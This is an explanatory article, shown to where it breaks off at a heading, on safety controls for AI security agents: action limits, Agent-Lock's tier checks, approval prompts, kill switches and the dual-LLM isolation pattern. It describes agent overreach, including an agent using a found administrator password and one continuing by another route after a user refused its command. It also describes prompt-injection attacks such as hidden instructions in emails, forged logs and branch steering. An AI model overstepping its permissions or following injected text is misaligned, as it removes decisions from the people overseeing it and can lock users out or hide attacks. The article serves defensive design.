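# Safety controls for autonomous AI security agents: kill switches, dual-model isolation and sandboxing

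## What security agents do and how they can cause harm

A security agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to investigate, test or defend computer systems with little human direction. Companies run these agents on their own networks to read logs and emails, judge whether an attack is under way and, in some products, act to stop it. The job requires access to sensitive systems, and much of what the agents read comes from strangers, some of them criminals. Engineers have therefore built controls for these agents, from simple lists of forbidden actions to switches that halt an agent.

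Many defensive agents work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, and their jobs give a fair picture of who works in a SOC. Analysts monitor the network and examine alerts. Engineers maintain the detection software, "red team" specialists look for weaknesses and blind spots in it, and a manager or chief information security officer oversees the work.

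Detection software raises an alert when activity matches a rule for suspicious behaviour. The rules are broad, so most alerts are triggered by legitimate activity. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts at large organisations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction correspond to confirmed break-ins. Analysts first triage each alert, either closing it or escalating it for deeper investigation. Escalating a harmless alert wastes a colleague's time, but closing a real one is worse because analysts may never look at it again.

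### From scripts to agents

SOC staff have long automated the dull parts of this work. The simplest tool is a script, a short program that does one chore, such as collecting logs from a list of machines. Larger platforms came next, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes the two main kinds in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). A SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers logs from across a network, compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises alerts. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform goes further by applying predefined "playbooks", which set out how to respond to a given event, such as by quarantining a machine or revoking a credential.

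A playbook is predictable because people can read it before it runs, but it isn't necessarily safe. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may misclassify ordinary behaviour as an incident, isolate the systems involved and disrupt services. The centre says these platforms are usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team.

Language-model agents choose each step based on the result of the previous one instead of running through a fixed sequence. This lets them follow leads that no playbook author foresaw, but it also means nobody can read the whole plan in advance.

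The authority that comes with this freedom varies. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) defines five levels. Level 0 is manual work. At Level 1 the software makes recommendations, and at Level 2 it proposes a response but waits for an analyst's approval before any critical action. At Level 3 agents carry out defined tasks alone and involve analysts only in exceptional cases. Level 4 has minimal human oversight.

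*Not all AI SOCs are created equal* (Page, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents to this year's SOC survey by SANS, a security training organisation, already use AI in the SOC, but only 36% have built it into a defined workflow. Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* recommends keeping fixed rules for the fastest decisions. These rules lock an account or isolate a device within seconds while agents investigate. Agents themselves cut off compromised accounts and devices only in the last of three stages on Microsoft's roadmap. Microsoft says that agents already automate 75% of phishing and malware investigations in its own live environments, under expert supervision. This vendor figure measures volume, and Microsoft does not give an error rate with it.

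### One alert, step by step

Suppose an employee receives a suspicious email asking for a password and presses the "report" button. The report creates an alert, which starts an agent. Microsoft introduced a product for this job, the Phishing Triage Agent, in March 2025 and has since made it generally available. Its documentation lists each of the agent's permissions, so it can serve as a guide to every step below except the last.

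The model in a security agent only produces text. Ordinary software called a harness gives it instructions and tools. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request for software to carry out an action, the harness carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model reaches a verdict. The tools run under an identity that holds the credentials, and the model can request any action that identity is permitted to take.

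| Step | What the agent reads | Permission it uses | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert arrives | The alert and related incidents | Read security data; manage alerts | The alert's owner and labels |
| It reads the email | Sender, subject, text, links, attachments | Read email content and metadata | Nothing |
| It searches the logs | Sign-ins, other recipients, earlier alerts | Read security data | Nothing |
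| It reaches a verdict | Everything it has collected | Manage alerts | Whether the alert stays open |
| It disables an account | The account's record | Change user accounts | Whether a person can log in |

At the second step, Microsoft's agent can open suspicious links and files in an analysis tool that runs them safely, and examine screenshots of the result. This step may rely on permission to access much more than one email. Security staff who reviewed reported messages in Microsoft's system used to need access to all the organisation's mail, according to *New Defender XDR permission scopes access to user-reported malware and phishing emails* on the independent blog Topedia. Microsoft scheduled a narrower permission, covering only the reported messages, for completion in May 2026.

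In this example, the agent searches the logs and finds that a second employee received the same message, and that this employee's account then signed in from two distant countries within an hour. Analysts call this sign-in pattern an "impossible traveller", and it suggests that someone else has the password.

Microsoft's agent then judges whether the threat is real. If so, it leaves the incident open for an analyst and takes no further action. If not, it closes the alert. Even an agent this limited therefore makes one consequential change, because closing an alert removes it from view.

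The agent in the example then disables the second employee's account. This is a response action, a step that changes a live system to stop an attack. None of the permissions on Microsoft's list covers it. The agent needs the right to alter user accounts, and with that right its mistakes can disrupt people's work as well as the alert queue. If the account belongs to a program that runs payroll or backups, disabling it by mistake can affect the whole organisation.

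### Prompt injection

The suspicious email is untrusted content, meaning any text or file that an outsider could have written or altered. Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that a model follows as if it were an instruction. The email's author could have addressed part of it to the agent, and if the model complies, the suspect can influence the investigation.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model, however, receives the operator's instructions and the attacker's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt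 injection risks* quotes the NCSC as saying "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

The damage from a successful injection depends on the agent's tools. The NCSC advises designers to treat a model as "inherently confusable" and to assume that a successful injection could be as bad as giving the attacker those tools directly. In the example, the attacker would have access to the organisation's mail and logs, and could close alerts and lock people out.

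Security agents are unusually exposed to text written by attackers. An office assistant mostly reads what colleagues wrote, with an occasional hostile message. A triage agent reads whatever looked suspicious, which is the part of the organisation's data most likely to contain an attacker's writing. The agent cannot skip this text, because it is the evidence under investigation.

Logs are also less trustworthy than they look, because the machine that writes them copies in names and other details that outsiders chose. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a design for agents that investigate intrusions into cloud systems, assumes that an attacker can write content that appears word for word in the logs the agent analyses. This assumption is still unusual, and neither an earlier log-analysis system nor a set of incident-response agents in the paper's comparison treats logs as untrusted. Practitioners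 are aware of the broader danger of prompt injection. Many of those interviewed by Thurner and colleagues raised it, although it was not on the list of risks put to them. The red team specialists worried most about tools with powerful permissions.

Injection also affects products that companies already use. In June 2025 the security start-up Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. An outsider could send a single email and obtain internal information that Copilot had access to, without the recipient clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world case of its kind in a production system.

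Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). EchoLeak is evidence of what researchers could do to a deployed product, but no one has shown that criminals did the same. The repair was slow, taking five months. Aim found the flaw in January, Microsoft attempted a fix in April, and more problems surfaced in May. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, blamed a basic flaw in the design of agents, which handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". The Copilot flaw could expose data, but an attacker who exploited the same weakness in a security agent might also be able to misuse its response actions.

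### Hostile input, honest error and overreach

An agent can do harm because hostile input misleads it, because it makes a mistake without being deceived, or because it exceeds its permissions while pursuing its task. These three causes may look identical from the outside. If the second employee's account is disabled, an attacker could have steered the agent, the agent could have mistaken a business trip for an intrusion, or it could have been right about the intrusion but had no authority to act.

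Honest error is the best measured of the three. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. They gave five common agent designs the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. All five ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best design wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70.2%.

The transcripts show how this happened. Agents tended to treat an empty search as evidence that the activity was harmless, when it showed only that one search had found nothing. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Having agents review their own verdicts made the results worse. One self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 correct ones, and another corrected 25 but overturned 132.

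The same team then built a design in which one agent commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete investigation. With the same model, the share of missed attack alerts fell to 3.1%. Analysts received 18.4% of all alerts, up from between 8.5% and 14.0% under the five earlier designs, but close to the 18% that came from the attack. This suggests that the earlier high miss rates were largely due to how those designs organised the work, rather than to a limit on what models can do. However, the test provides little evidence about how the new design would handle a patient intruder who makes less noise, because all but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of scanning.

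Agents can also interrupt legitimate business by mistaking normal activity for an attack. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft. The same manager feared that an automated response might block a legitimate partner or isolate a critical server. One analyst thought automated actions were too risky, but another thought delay was more dangerous and said an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

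Most of the interviewees wanted models to lean towards false alarms. This makes sense as long as a person makes the final decision, since a person can easily discard a false alarm. It makes less sense once the agent disables accounts by itself, because every false alarm then locks somebody out. Human review may also become less thorough over time. Almost all the interviewees rated over-reliance highest among the risks they discussed, and the manager with the backup problem said it develops when the tool works, someone skips a check, and skipping becomes a habit. These are perceptions that the researchers gathered between January 2025 and April 2026, and they do not show how often reviews lapse.

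An agent can overreach even when nobody has attacked it and it has the facts right. Suppose the agent in the example has no right to disable accounts, but finds an administrator's password in a file and uses it to disable the account. It may well be right that the account needs disabling. The harm is that it made a decision the organisation had reserved for a person. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a public case of this kind of overreach.

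Careless set-up can give an agent more access than its task requires. Microsoft lets customers run its triage agent under either a new identity or an existing user account. With an existing account, the agent inherits all of that account's permissions, so it could go well beyond its task without breaking any technical rule. Microsoft recommends creating a new identity with only the permissions the agent needs.

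### Where the controls act

Each of the main controls acts on a different part of the loop.

Action limits are rules about what an agent may do. Software outside the model enforces them after the model makes a tool call and before the harness executes it. In the email example, a rule might let the agent disable an ordinary employee's account but require an analyst's approval to disable an administrator's. The rule applies whether the request came from an injection, an error or overreach. However, action limits don't assess whether the agent has a good reason to act, so an agent with permission to close alerts can still close the wrong one.

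Dual-model isolation restricts what the planner can read by splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content but cannot call tools. This split applies when the agent opens the email and searches the logs. It addresses Gruss's complaint about mixing trusted and untrusted data, because text in the email never reaches the model that can disable an account. The quarantined model can still misjudge the email, by accident or because the email misled it, and pass a wrong answer to the privileged model.

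A sandbox is a restricted environment around the whole loop that limits which files, machines and networks a running agent can reach. For the email agent, permissions already impose many of these limits. Sandboxes matter more for agents that run their own programs or test a company's systems by attacking them, because such an agent may find routes that no one thought to list.

A kill switch is a control outside the model that halts an agent or removes the access it needs to continue. Administrators can pause or remove Microsoft's phishing agent from its management page. If the agent runs under a user account, it also stops when that account's authentication expires. Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not reverse earlier ones, so the second employee stays locked out until someone restores their account.

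## Limiting which response actions an agent may take

The easiest way to limit a security agent is to write the limit into its instructions, such as a rule never to disable an administrator's account without asking an analyst. But the model may stop applying the rule during a long investigation, or follow injected text that contradicts it.

A check in code doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Before the harness acts, an ordinary program looks up who owns the account, and nothing in a suspicious email can change the result. Engineers can write such a rule for every action the agent might request. Listing the programs running on a laptop might always be allowed, stopping one might need approval, and erasing logs might stay forbidden even if an analyst agrees. The check also has to ignore any claim of approval in the model's request, since a misled model could otherwise approve its own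 actions. Approval needs a channel the model can't write to, such as a separate web page where the analyst confirms with a fingerprint.

In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) compared putting an approval policy in the prompt with having a program apply it to the finished plans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 drafted response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC, choosing from five actions. Two of these, isolating a machine and restoring one, required approval. With the policy in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules far more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often. The program removed 466 actions that lacked approval, and the plans still matched as many of the steps that human analysts had taken in the same incidents.

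The models only drafted plans for analysts to review, and an analyst might have approved some of the 466 removed actions and rejected others, so the removals can't all be counted as averted accidents. But the experiment does show that adding a rule to a prompt can backfire, and that the effect varies by model. The program, by contrast, always gives the same result for the same plan.

Code can also confine the agent to a short list of actions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, a 2026 paper, describes a SOC agent that works this way. A successful injection can still make the agent choose the wrong action, but only from the list. The principle is older than language models. The paper cites guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, that limits automated responses in factory and power plant control systems to actions that operators have vetted.

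### Agent-Lock's tiers and checks

A list of permitted actions is not enough on its own, because the same action can be trivial on one machine and disastrous on another. Isolating an intern's laptop inconveniences one person, but isolating a domain controller, the server that checks passwords across a Windows network, can stop everyone from logging in. In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington builds a design called Agent-Lock around this difference. Addington presented the paper in February 2026 at a workshop of NDSS, an academic security conference.

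Agent-Lock is a program that sits between the agent and the tools that change live systems. It treats the agent as an untrusted operator, which may propose any action but can't authorise one. The program checks each proposal against seven registers, which cover the company's machines, user accounts, maintenance windows, approved changes, the number of disruptive actions the agent may still take, the connections between systems, and the trustworthiness of each source of evidence.

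Before the model reads anything, software removes or neutralises text in the logs that resembles instructions, and labels each field with its source. The model must then submit its plan as a structured record of the action, the target, the evidence and a way to undo the action. Agent-Lock compares this record with the registers and allows the action, blocks it or escalates it to a person. It also checks the action together with earlier ones, because several small steps can add up to a serious disruption.

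The register assigns each machine a tier from 0 to 3. Tier 0 holds the systems that everything else depends on, such as domain controllers. Agent-Lock also treats any machine missing from the register as Tier 0. It always blocks disruptive actions against Tier 0 machines rather than sending them to an analyst for approval, so anyone who wants to isolate a domain controller has to do it without the agent.

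In the lower tiers, the agent may act alone if the action is low-risk, stays within its quota, rests on trusted evidence and falls in an approved time window. Ambiguous or high-impact actions go to a person, as do bursts of more than three medium-risk actions within a minute. Addington does not fully list the actions that meet each criterion.

Agent-Lock gives each source of evidence a trust score τ between 0 and 1 and updates it after each outcome. A disruptive action in the lower tiers needs evidence from a source whose score is above a set threshold. After a good outcome the new score is (1 − η)τ + η, and after a bad one it is (1 − η)τ, where η controls how fast the score moves. Suppose a source has a score of 0.90, η is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.85. One bad outcome lowers the score to 0.81, and the source then needs three good outcomes to qualify again.

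### The Tier-0 guarantee

Addington proves a "Tier-0 non-disruption property". If an attacker has tampered with at most one of the log records that the agent uses in a decision step, then no action the agent carries out in that step can disrupt a Tier-0 asset. In the paper's notation, *a* is the proposed action, A_D is the set of disruptive actions and R_asset is the register of machines. The guarantee comes from this rule:

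Π_tier0: BLOCK ← (a ∈ A_D) ∧ (target(a) ∈ R_asset[Tier-0])

Agent-Lock blocks any disruptive action whose target is listed in the register as Tier 0. The paper's examples of disruptive actions are isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking a user's access and changing access rules.

The proof needs three assumptions. The register must label every Tier-0 asset correctly. The tools must do exactly what Agent-Lock allowed, with no side effects that the design doesn't account for. The attacker can alter one log record per decision step, but not the register or Agent-Lock's code.

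An action reaches a live system only if the verdict is "allow". A forged log can change what the model proposes, and might lead it to propose shutting down a domain controller. But the log can't change the register or the rule, so the verdict on that proposal is still "block".

This argument holds even if the attacker has forged every log the agent reads, not just one record, as long as the register stays intact. The guarantee against forged logs is therefore stronger than stated, but it depends almost entirely on the register. Treating unknown machines as Tier 0 protects against missing entries but not wrong ones. The prototype copies the register from the company's inventory once an hour and stores the labels for up to 60 minutes, so a server that has just become critical could keep its old label for an hour or more.

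The guarantee also covers only actions aimed directly at a Tier-0 asset. An action on a less important machine can cause the same outage if a critical system relies on that machine. Agent-Lock addresses part of this problem with a separate rule that predicts the effect of a series of actions and blocks any series that would cut the SOC off from its monitoring tools or login systems. How well this rule works depends on how accurate the company's map of system dependencies is.

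The guarantee doesn't cover other mistakes, such as isolating a payroll server in Tier 1 or closing a real alert. The block also applies when the agent is right, so if an intruder has taken over a domain controller, the agent can't isolate it and the response has to wait for a person. The sample code in the paper's appendix blocks only shutdown and isolation, two of the four disruptive actions in the formal statement, so a company that copied it would get a weaker guarantee than the one in the proof.

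### How Agent-Lock performed

Addington tested the design on 50 synthetic incidents, built from a public dataset of network attacks and run five times each. Twenty were genuine threats and 15 were unusual but harmless events. Another ten contained prompt injections, and five used forged logs to make the company's own machines look suspicious. The comparison included the same agent with no checks and with only a check that its requests were correctly formatted.

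| Measure | No checks | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action carried out on genuine threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong or destructive action on harmless events | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive action on injections and forged logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Valid actions blocked by mistake | – | – | 6% |

Agent-Lock eliminated the harmful actions but reduced successful responses by four percentage points, which seems worthwhile. However, the test included only 15 hostile cases, and an agent that failed one in ten would still pass all 15 about a fifth of the time. The agent also ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the rates measured without checks are a poor guide to current models.

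When Addington switched off the check on evidence sources, eight of the ten injections succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because eight is more than half of the 15 hostile cases, yet the agent with no checks at all did harm in only 22% of hostile runs. The paper doesn't explain why removing one check should be so much worse than removing all of them.

The paper also names four measures that matter to a SOC manager: response time, outages of Tier-0 systems, lost connections to monitoring and login systems, and cases escalated to people. It reports no separate result for any of them. The missing count of escalated cases matters most, because a system can avoid many mistakes by handing difficult cases to analysts. The nearest figure for response time is the delay the check adds, which averages 54 milliseconds, compared with the two to five seconds the model takes to answer.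 The experiment covered only the check on individual plans, so the rules for series of actions remain untested.

### What deployed products may do alone

Vendors publish much less about the limits on their agents. Microsoft (2026) made Perception, a system of cooperating security agents, generally available in November. Its red agents look for ways into the customer's network, blue agents triage alerts and investigate attacks, and green agents fix weaknesses. Blackpoint Cyber (2026), a company that monitors networks for IT service firms and their clients, released an agent in July that responds to attacks that use stolen passwords. The table compares both products with Agent-Lock and *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), another research design for SOC agents.

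| System | What the agent may do alone | What goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Lock | Low-risk actions backed by trusted evidence, outside Tier 0 | Ambiguous or high-impact actions |
| SENTINEL-RL | Reversible actions, after an automated check | Irreversible, high-stakes network changes |
| Blackpoint's agent | Suspend an account, force a password reset, disrupt active sessions | Cases below a confidence threshold |
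| Microsoft Perception | Triage alerts, investigate attacks, recommend responses | "Critical" or "high-impact" actions |

Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking* describes an agent that can lock people out of their Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts once its confidence in an attack is high enough. The company puts the average time to stop an attack at under two minutes, and the fastest at 21 seconds. It says it ran the model alongside human analysts until the model's recommendations consistently matched their judgement. It does not say how often accounts are wrongly suspended, which a customer would need to know to judge the confidence threshold. Its descriptions of the training data are also inconsistent. The announcement cites millions of accounts and thousands of breaches, while a press release from the same day cites nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches.

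A confidence threshold doesn't protect against an agent that is confident but wrong. Agent-Lock's tiers still limit the damage in that case. Blackpoint's announcements don't mention any accounts that its agent must leave alone, but an administrator can easily restore an account it suspends by mistake. *SENTINEL-RL* makes reversibility the main test of what an agent may do on its own. But restoring an account doesn't undo the harm caused while it was suspended, such as a missed payroll run.

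The limits on Perception are less clear. Microsoft promises human approval for "critical" and "high-impact" actions on its product page but doesn't list them, so a customer can't tell from the page whether disabling an ordinary employee's account needs approval. When Microsoft announced the system in July, the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted that officials gave no specifics on how its "actuators", the mechanism through which agents act, would work.

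Microsoft seems to have started cautiously. According to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, Microsoft held autonomous fixes back from the initial preview. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, lists four blue team agents and the Recon Agent as generally available. Microsoft says the triage agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue, while the investigation agent recommends steps such as isolating a device.

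### Human approval, speed and habit

All four systems leave some decisions to people, with good reason. An analyst may know things that aren't in the logs, for example that the finance director is travelling this week. An analyst can also check the evidence separately when an attacker may have misled the agent, and can answer for the decision afterwards.

The obvious objection to requiring human approval is that it slows the response. Addington argues that an agent whose every decision needs review is merely a recommender system. Microsoft reports that a phishing campaign took roughly 14 days to run its course a year ago, while comparable activity recently took 85 minutes and spread from 10 targeted users to 3,000. A five-minute approval could still limit an attack like that, but one that waits until morning could not, so the objection is strongest for companies with nobody on duty at night.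 However, Microsoft and Blackpoint both sell faster response, and their figures measure the speed of attacks and automated responses, not the delay that human approval adds.

Researchers have measured approval by habit more directly, mostly with coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. The company therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check by a model blocked 89% of the same commands.

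Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with its automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a practice environment where mistakes had few consequences. SOC analysts, whose job is to look for threats, might do better, although they too face long queues of mostly harmless items. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and many response actions fall into that category. Another of its figures may support this advice. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to examine a whole plan more closely than one of many small requests.

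What an approval prompt shows also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo the action. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach. Refusing one command may therefore do little if the agent can get the same result with another.

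Rules written in advance would spare people most of these prompts, but they can block less overreach than the prompts do, depending on who writes them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who approved actions step by step with others who wrote their own permission policies. The step-by-step group approved 40% of the overreaching actions that appeared in prompts. Even so, in the first randomised sample of 94 people, the participants' own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval did. A security team will probably write better rules than study volunteers, and it can test them before relying on them. Addington recommends that a colleague review every change to the rules, and that the team replay past incidents against the new version before it goes live.

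## The dual-model pattern: one model acts, another reads untrusted content

An action limit catches a bad request only after the model has made it. The dual-model pattern is meant to keep an attacker's text away from the large language model (LLM) that makes the requests. Simon Willison (2023), the software developer who named prompt injection, proposed it in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He had in mind personal assistants that read their owner's email and act on it. The same problem is worse for an agent that triages suspicious emails.

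Willison doubted that the alternatives would work. He expected users to click through approval prompts out of habit, and he expected a model trained to spot injections to miss some, because nobody can predict the form of every attack. The proposal therefore assumes that any model that reads untrusted text may follow instructions in it.

Only the privileged model has tools, because the quarantined model reads untrusted text and could "go rogue at any moment", in Willison's words. The controller, an ordinary program, runs both models, carries out tool calls and displays results to the user. It stores untrusted text under names such as `$VAR1`, and the privileged model refers to the text only by those names.

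### The email example

In Willison's example, the user asks the assistant to summarise the latest email. This takes ten messages.

| Message | What happens | What the privileged model sees | What the quarantined model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a summary of the latest email | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| 2 | The controller passes on the request | The user's request | Nothing |
| 3 | The privileged model asks for the latest email, to be stored as `$VAR1` | Its own tool call | Nothing |
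| 4 | The controller fetches the email and stores it | The name `$VAR1` | Nothing |
| 5 | The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1` | The name `$VAR1` | Nothing |
| 6 | The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends it on | Nothing new | The whole email |
| 7 | The quarantined model writes a summary | Nothing new | The email and its own summary |
| 8 | The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and reports that it is ready | The name `$VAR2` | Nothing new |
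| 9 | The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user | The name `$VAR2` | Nothing new |
| 10 | The controller inserts the summary and displays it | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The privileged model, which can delete mail, receives only the user's request and two variable names, never the email or its summary. If the email hides an instruction to delete the user's mail, the quarantined model may follow it, but it has no way to delete anything, so the most it can do is write a false summary.

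The controller replaces names with the text they stand for only after the privileged model has decided what to do. A bug in the controller could therefore defeat the whole design. Willison worried that developers adding features would eventually let untrusted text through to the privileged model, and called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant clumsier.

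### What the separation guarantees

Hidden instructions cannot add a tool call to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, calls this property control flow integrity. The planner alone determines which tool calls run, in what order and under what conditions.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes the remaining risk using a mathematical model of agents with computer-checked proofs. In Dongol's version of the dual-LLM pattern, an injection can only corrupt the quarantined model's answer. But the attacker chooses how to corrupt it, and the false answer may depend on everything that model receives, including secrets. It is therefore safer to give the quarantined model as little as possible. If it receives a suspicious email along with the employee's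 other mail, its answer could reveal something from either.

The guarantee also holds only if whatever the user types is safe. If an analyst pastes lines from a log into the agent's chat window, untrusted content goes straight to the privileged model, bypassing the separation between the two models.

### False answers and misled readers

A planned tool call can still do harm if it contains a false value. Suppose a triage agent plans to find the account that a phishing email compromised and disable it. The quarantined model reads the evidence and returns an account name, which the controller stores as a variable. The privileged model, which does not see the name, then instructs the controller to disable that account. If injected text made the quarantined model return the wrong name, the agent makes the call it planned but locks out the wrong person.

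Google DeepMind researchers pointed out this flaw in their paper on CaMeL, a design that tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025) then acknowledged it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A check on the real target, such as Agent-Lock's, would still apply to the call but might let it through if the wrong account belonged to an ordinary employee.

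A false answer can also determine which part of a plan runs. A triage plan might close the alert if the email is harmless and escalate it otherwise. Both outcomes are legitimate, and the attacker only has to bring about the wrong one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering. It is a serious weakness in triage because closing the alert is enough for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

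People can be misled too. In the email example, the user reads text from a model that a stranger may have influenced. Willison feared that such text could persuade users to copy their private data and paste it into an attacker's website. Links and images are also risky, because just displaying an image can send data to whoever hosts it. Willison would therefore allow only approved addresses. Willison generally distrusts AI detectors but suggested using a model to warn users about suspicious requests, because an unnecessary warning does little harm. A SOC analyst reading an agent's summary of an incident faces the same risk, and may have the authority to disable accounts or close the case.

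### Why free text undoes the separation

Variables work well when the privileged model only has to pass content along. But a triage agent must choose its next step based on the email's content, which the privileged model can't infer from the name `$VAR2`. Letting the privileged model read the summary is a tempting solution.

The quarantined model reads the attacker's text, so its summary may repeat the attacker's instruction, perhaps in different words. The privileged model then reads that instruction and has the tools to carry it out. Willison wrote that developers should treat all output from the quarantined model as "potentially radioactive".

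Some designs with the same name do pass free text back. The "dual-LLM" defence in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, has the quarantined model summarise every tool result for the privileged model. In *The dual-LLM pattern in 200 words*, Chi calls this approach "dual-LLM cosplay" and accuses many vendors of selling it. Chi's employer, Archestra, sells security software for AI agents and so competes with some of those vendors, but the criticism follows directly from Willison's rule.

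A weaker design may still stop many attacks. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested 649 attacks that had worked against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. Separating the agents and their tools reduced the success rate to 0.31% (two attacks), even without a structured format for messages between the agents. With the format alone, 14.18% (92 attacks) succeeded, and with both measures, none did.

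This suggests that separating the tools provides most of the protection. However, the researchers selected these attacks because they beat a single agent. An attacker who knows that another model will summarise the text can write it accordingly, so the two remaining attacks are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. A design that passes summaries may be much safer than a single agent, but it no longer offers a guarantee.

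### Archestra's multiple-choice answers

Willison's proposal already contained a safer way to pass information back. If the quarantined model has to sort text into fixed categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them before passing it on, and reject any answer that contains an injected instruction instead.

Archestra built its version around this exception. Iskhakov (2025), in *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern*, compares it to the children's game "Guess Who?", in which players identify a hidden character by asking yes-or-no questions. The privileged model writes a question with numbered answers, and the quarantined model replies with a number. They repeat this for several rounds until the privileged model has enough information to act.

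Iskhakov's example is a message on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. The message mentions a typo and hides an instruction to publish the company's secrets. The privileged model sends questions about whether the message contains a request, what type of request it is, whether it mentions specific files and whether it is urgent. The answers describe a non-urgent request to change the documentation and confirm that it mentions files, but the privileged model never receives the hidden instruction.

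The second question has five possible answers. If the other three have two each, the quarantined model can describe the message in only 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 ways. An attacker who fully controls that model can choose the most misleading of these descriptions but can't add another. The answers can still be false. For example, the attacker could have a minor request labelled as an urgent security issue, and the harm would depend on what the agent does with such issues.

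Names and identifiers don't fit into multiple-choice answers, so Archestra keeps them outside the privileged model's context until the system writes its final response. When the questions don't settle a case, a person decides. Iskhakov says this is rare but gives no figures.

A short text field would be more convenient, but it isn't clear how short it has to be to be safe. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) suggest that a coding agent could read descriptions of outside software in a strict format, with names of at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive this. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, is less sure, because even a name that short can suggest a harmful action. Chi bans free text from the quarantined model but allows "a short string slot" when the planner requests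 one, which carries the same risk.

Archestra's staff explained in a Slack thread started by the user Dieter_be that customers switch the pattern on for individual tools. Archestra's *AI Tool Guardrails* lists it as one of four ways to treat a tool's result. The other three are accepting the result as safe, blocking it, and marking it as sensitive, which restricts what the agent may do next.

By late November 2026, Archestra's documentation had changed again. *Guardrails* describes a beta system in which fixed rules decide whether each tool call may run. The dual-model pattern is now one of several ways to unblock an agent, which can hand a risky document to a second agent that must reply in a strict format. Archestra says this prevents injected instructions from reaching the first agent, but a format with an open text field could let them through.

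### The cost of a narrow channel

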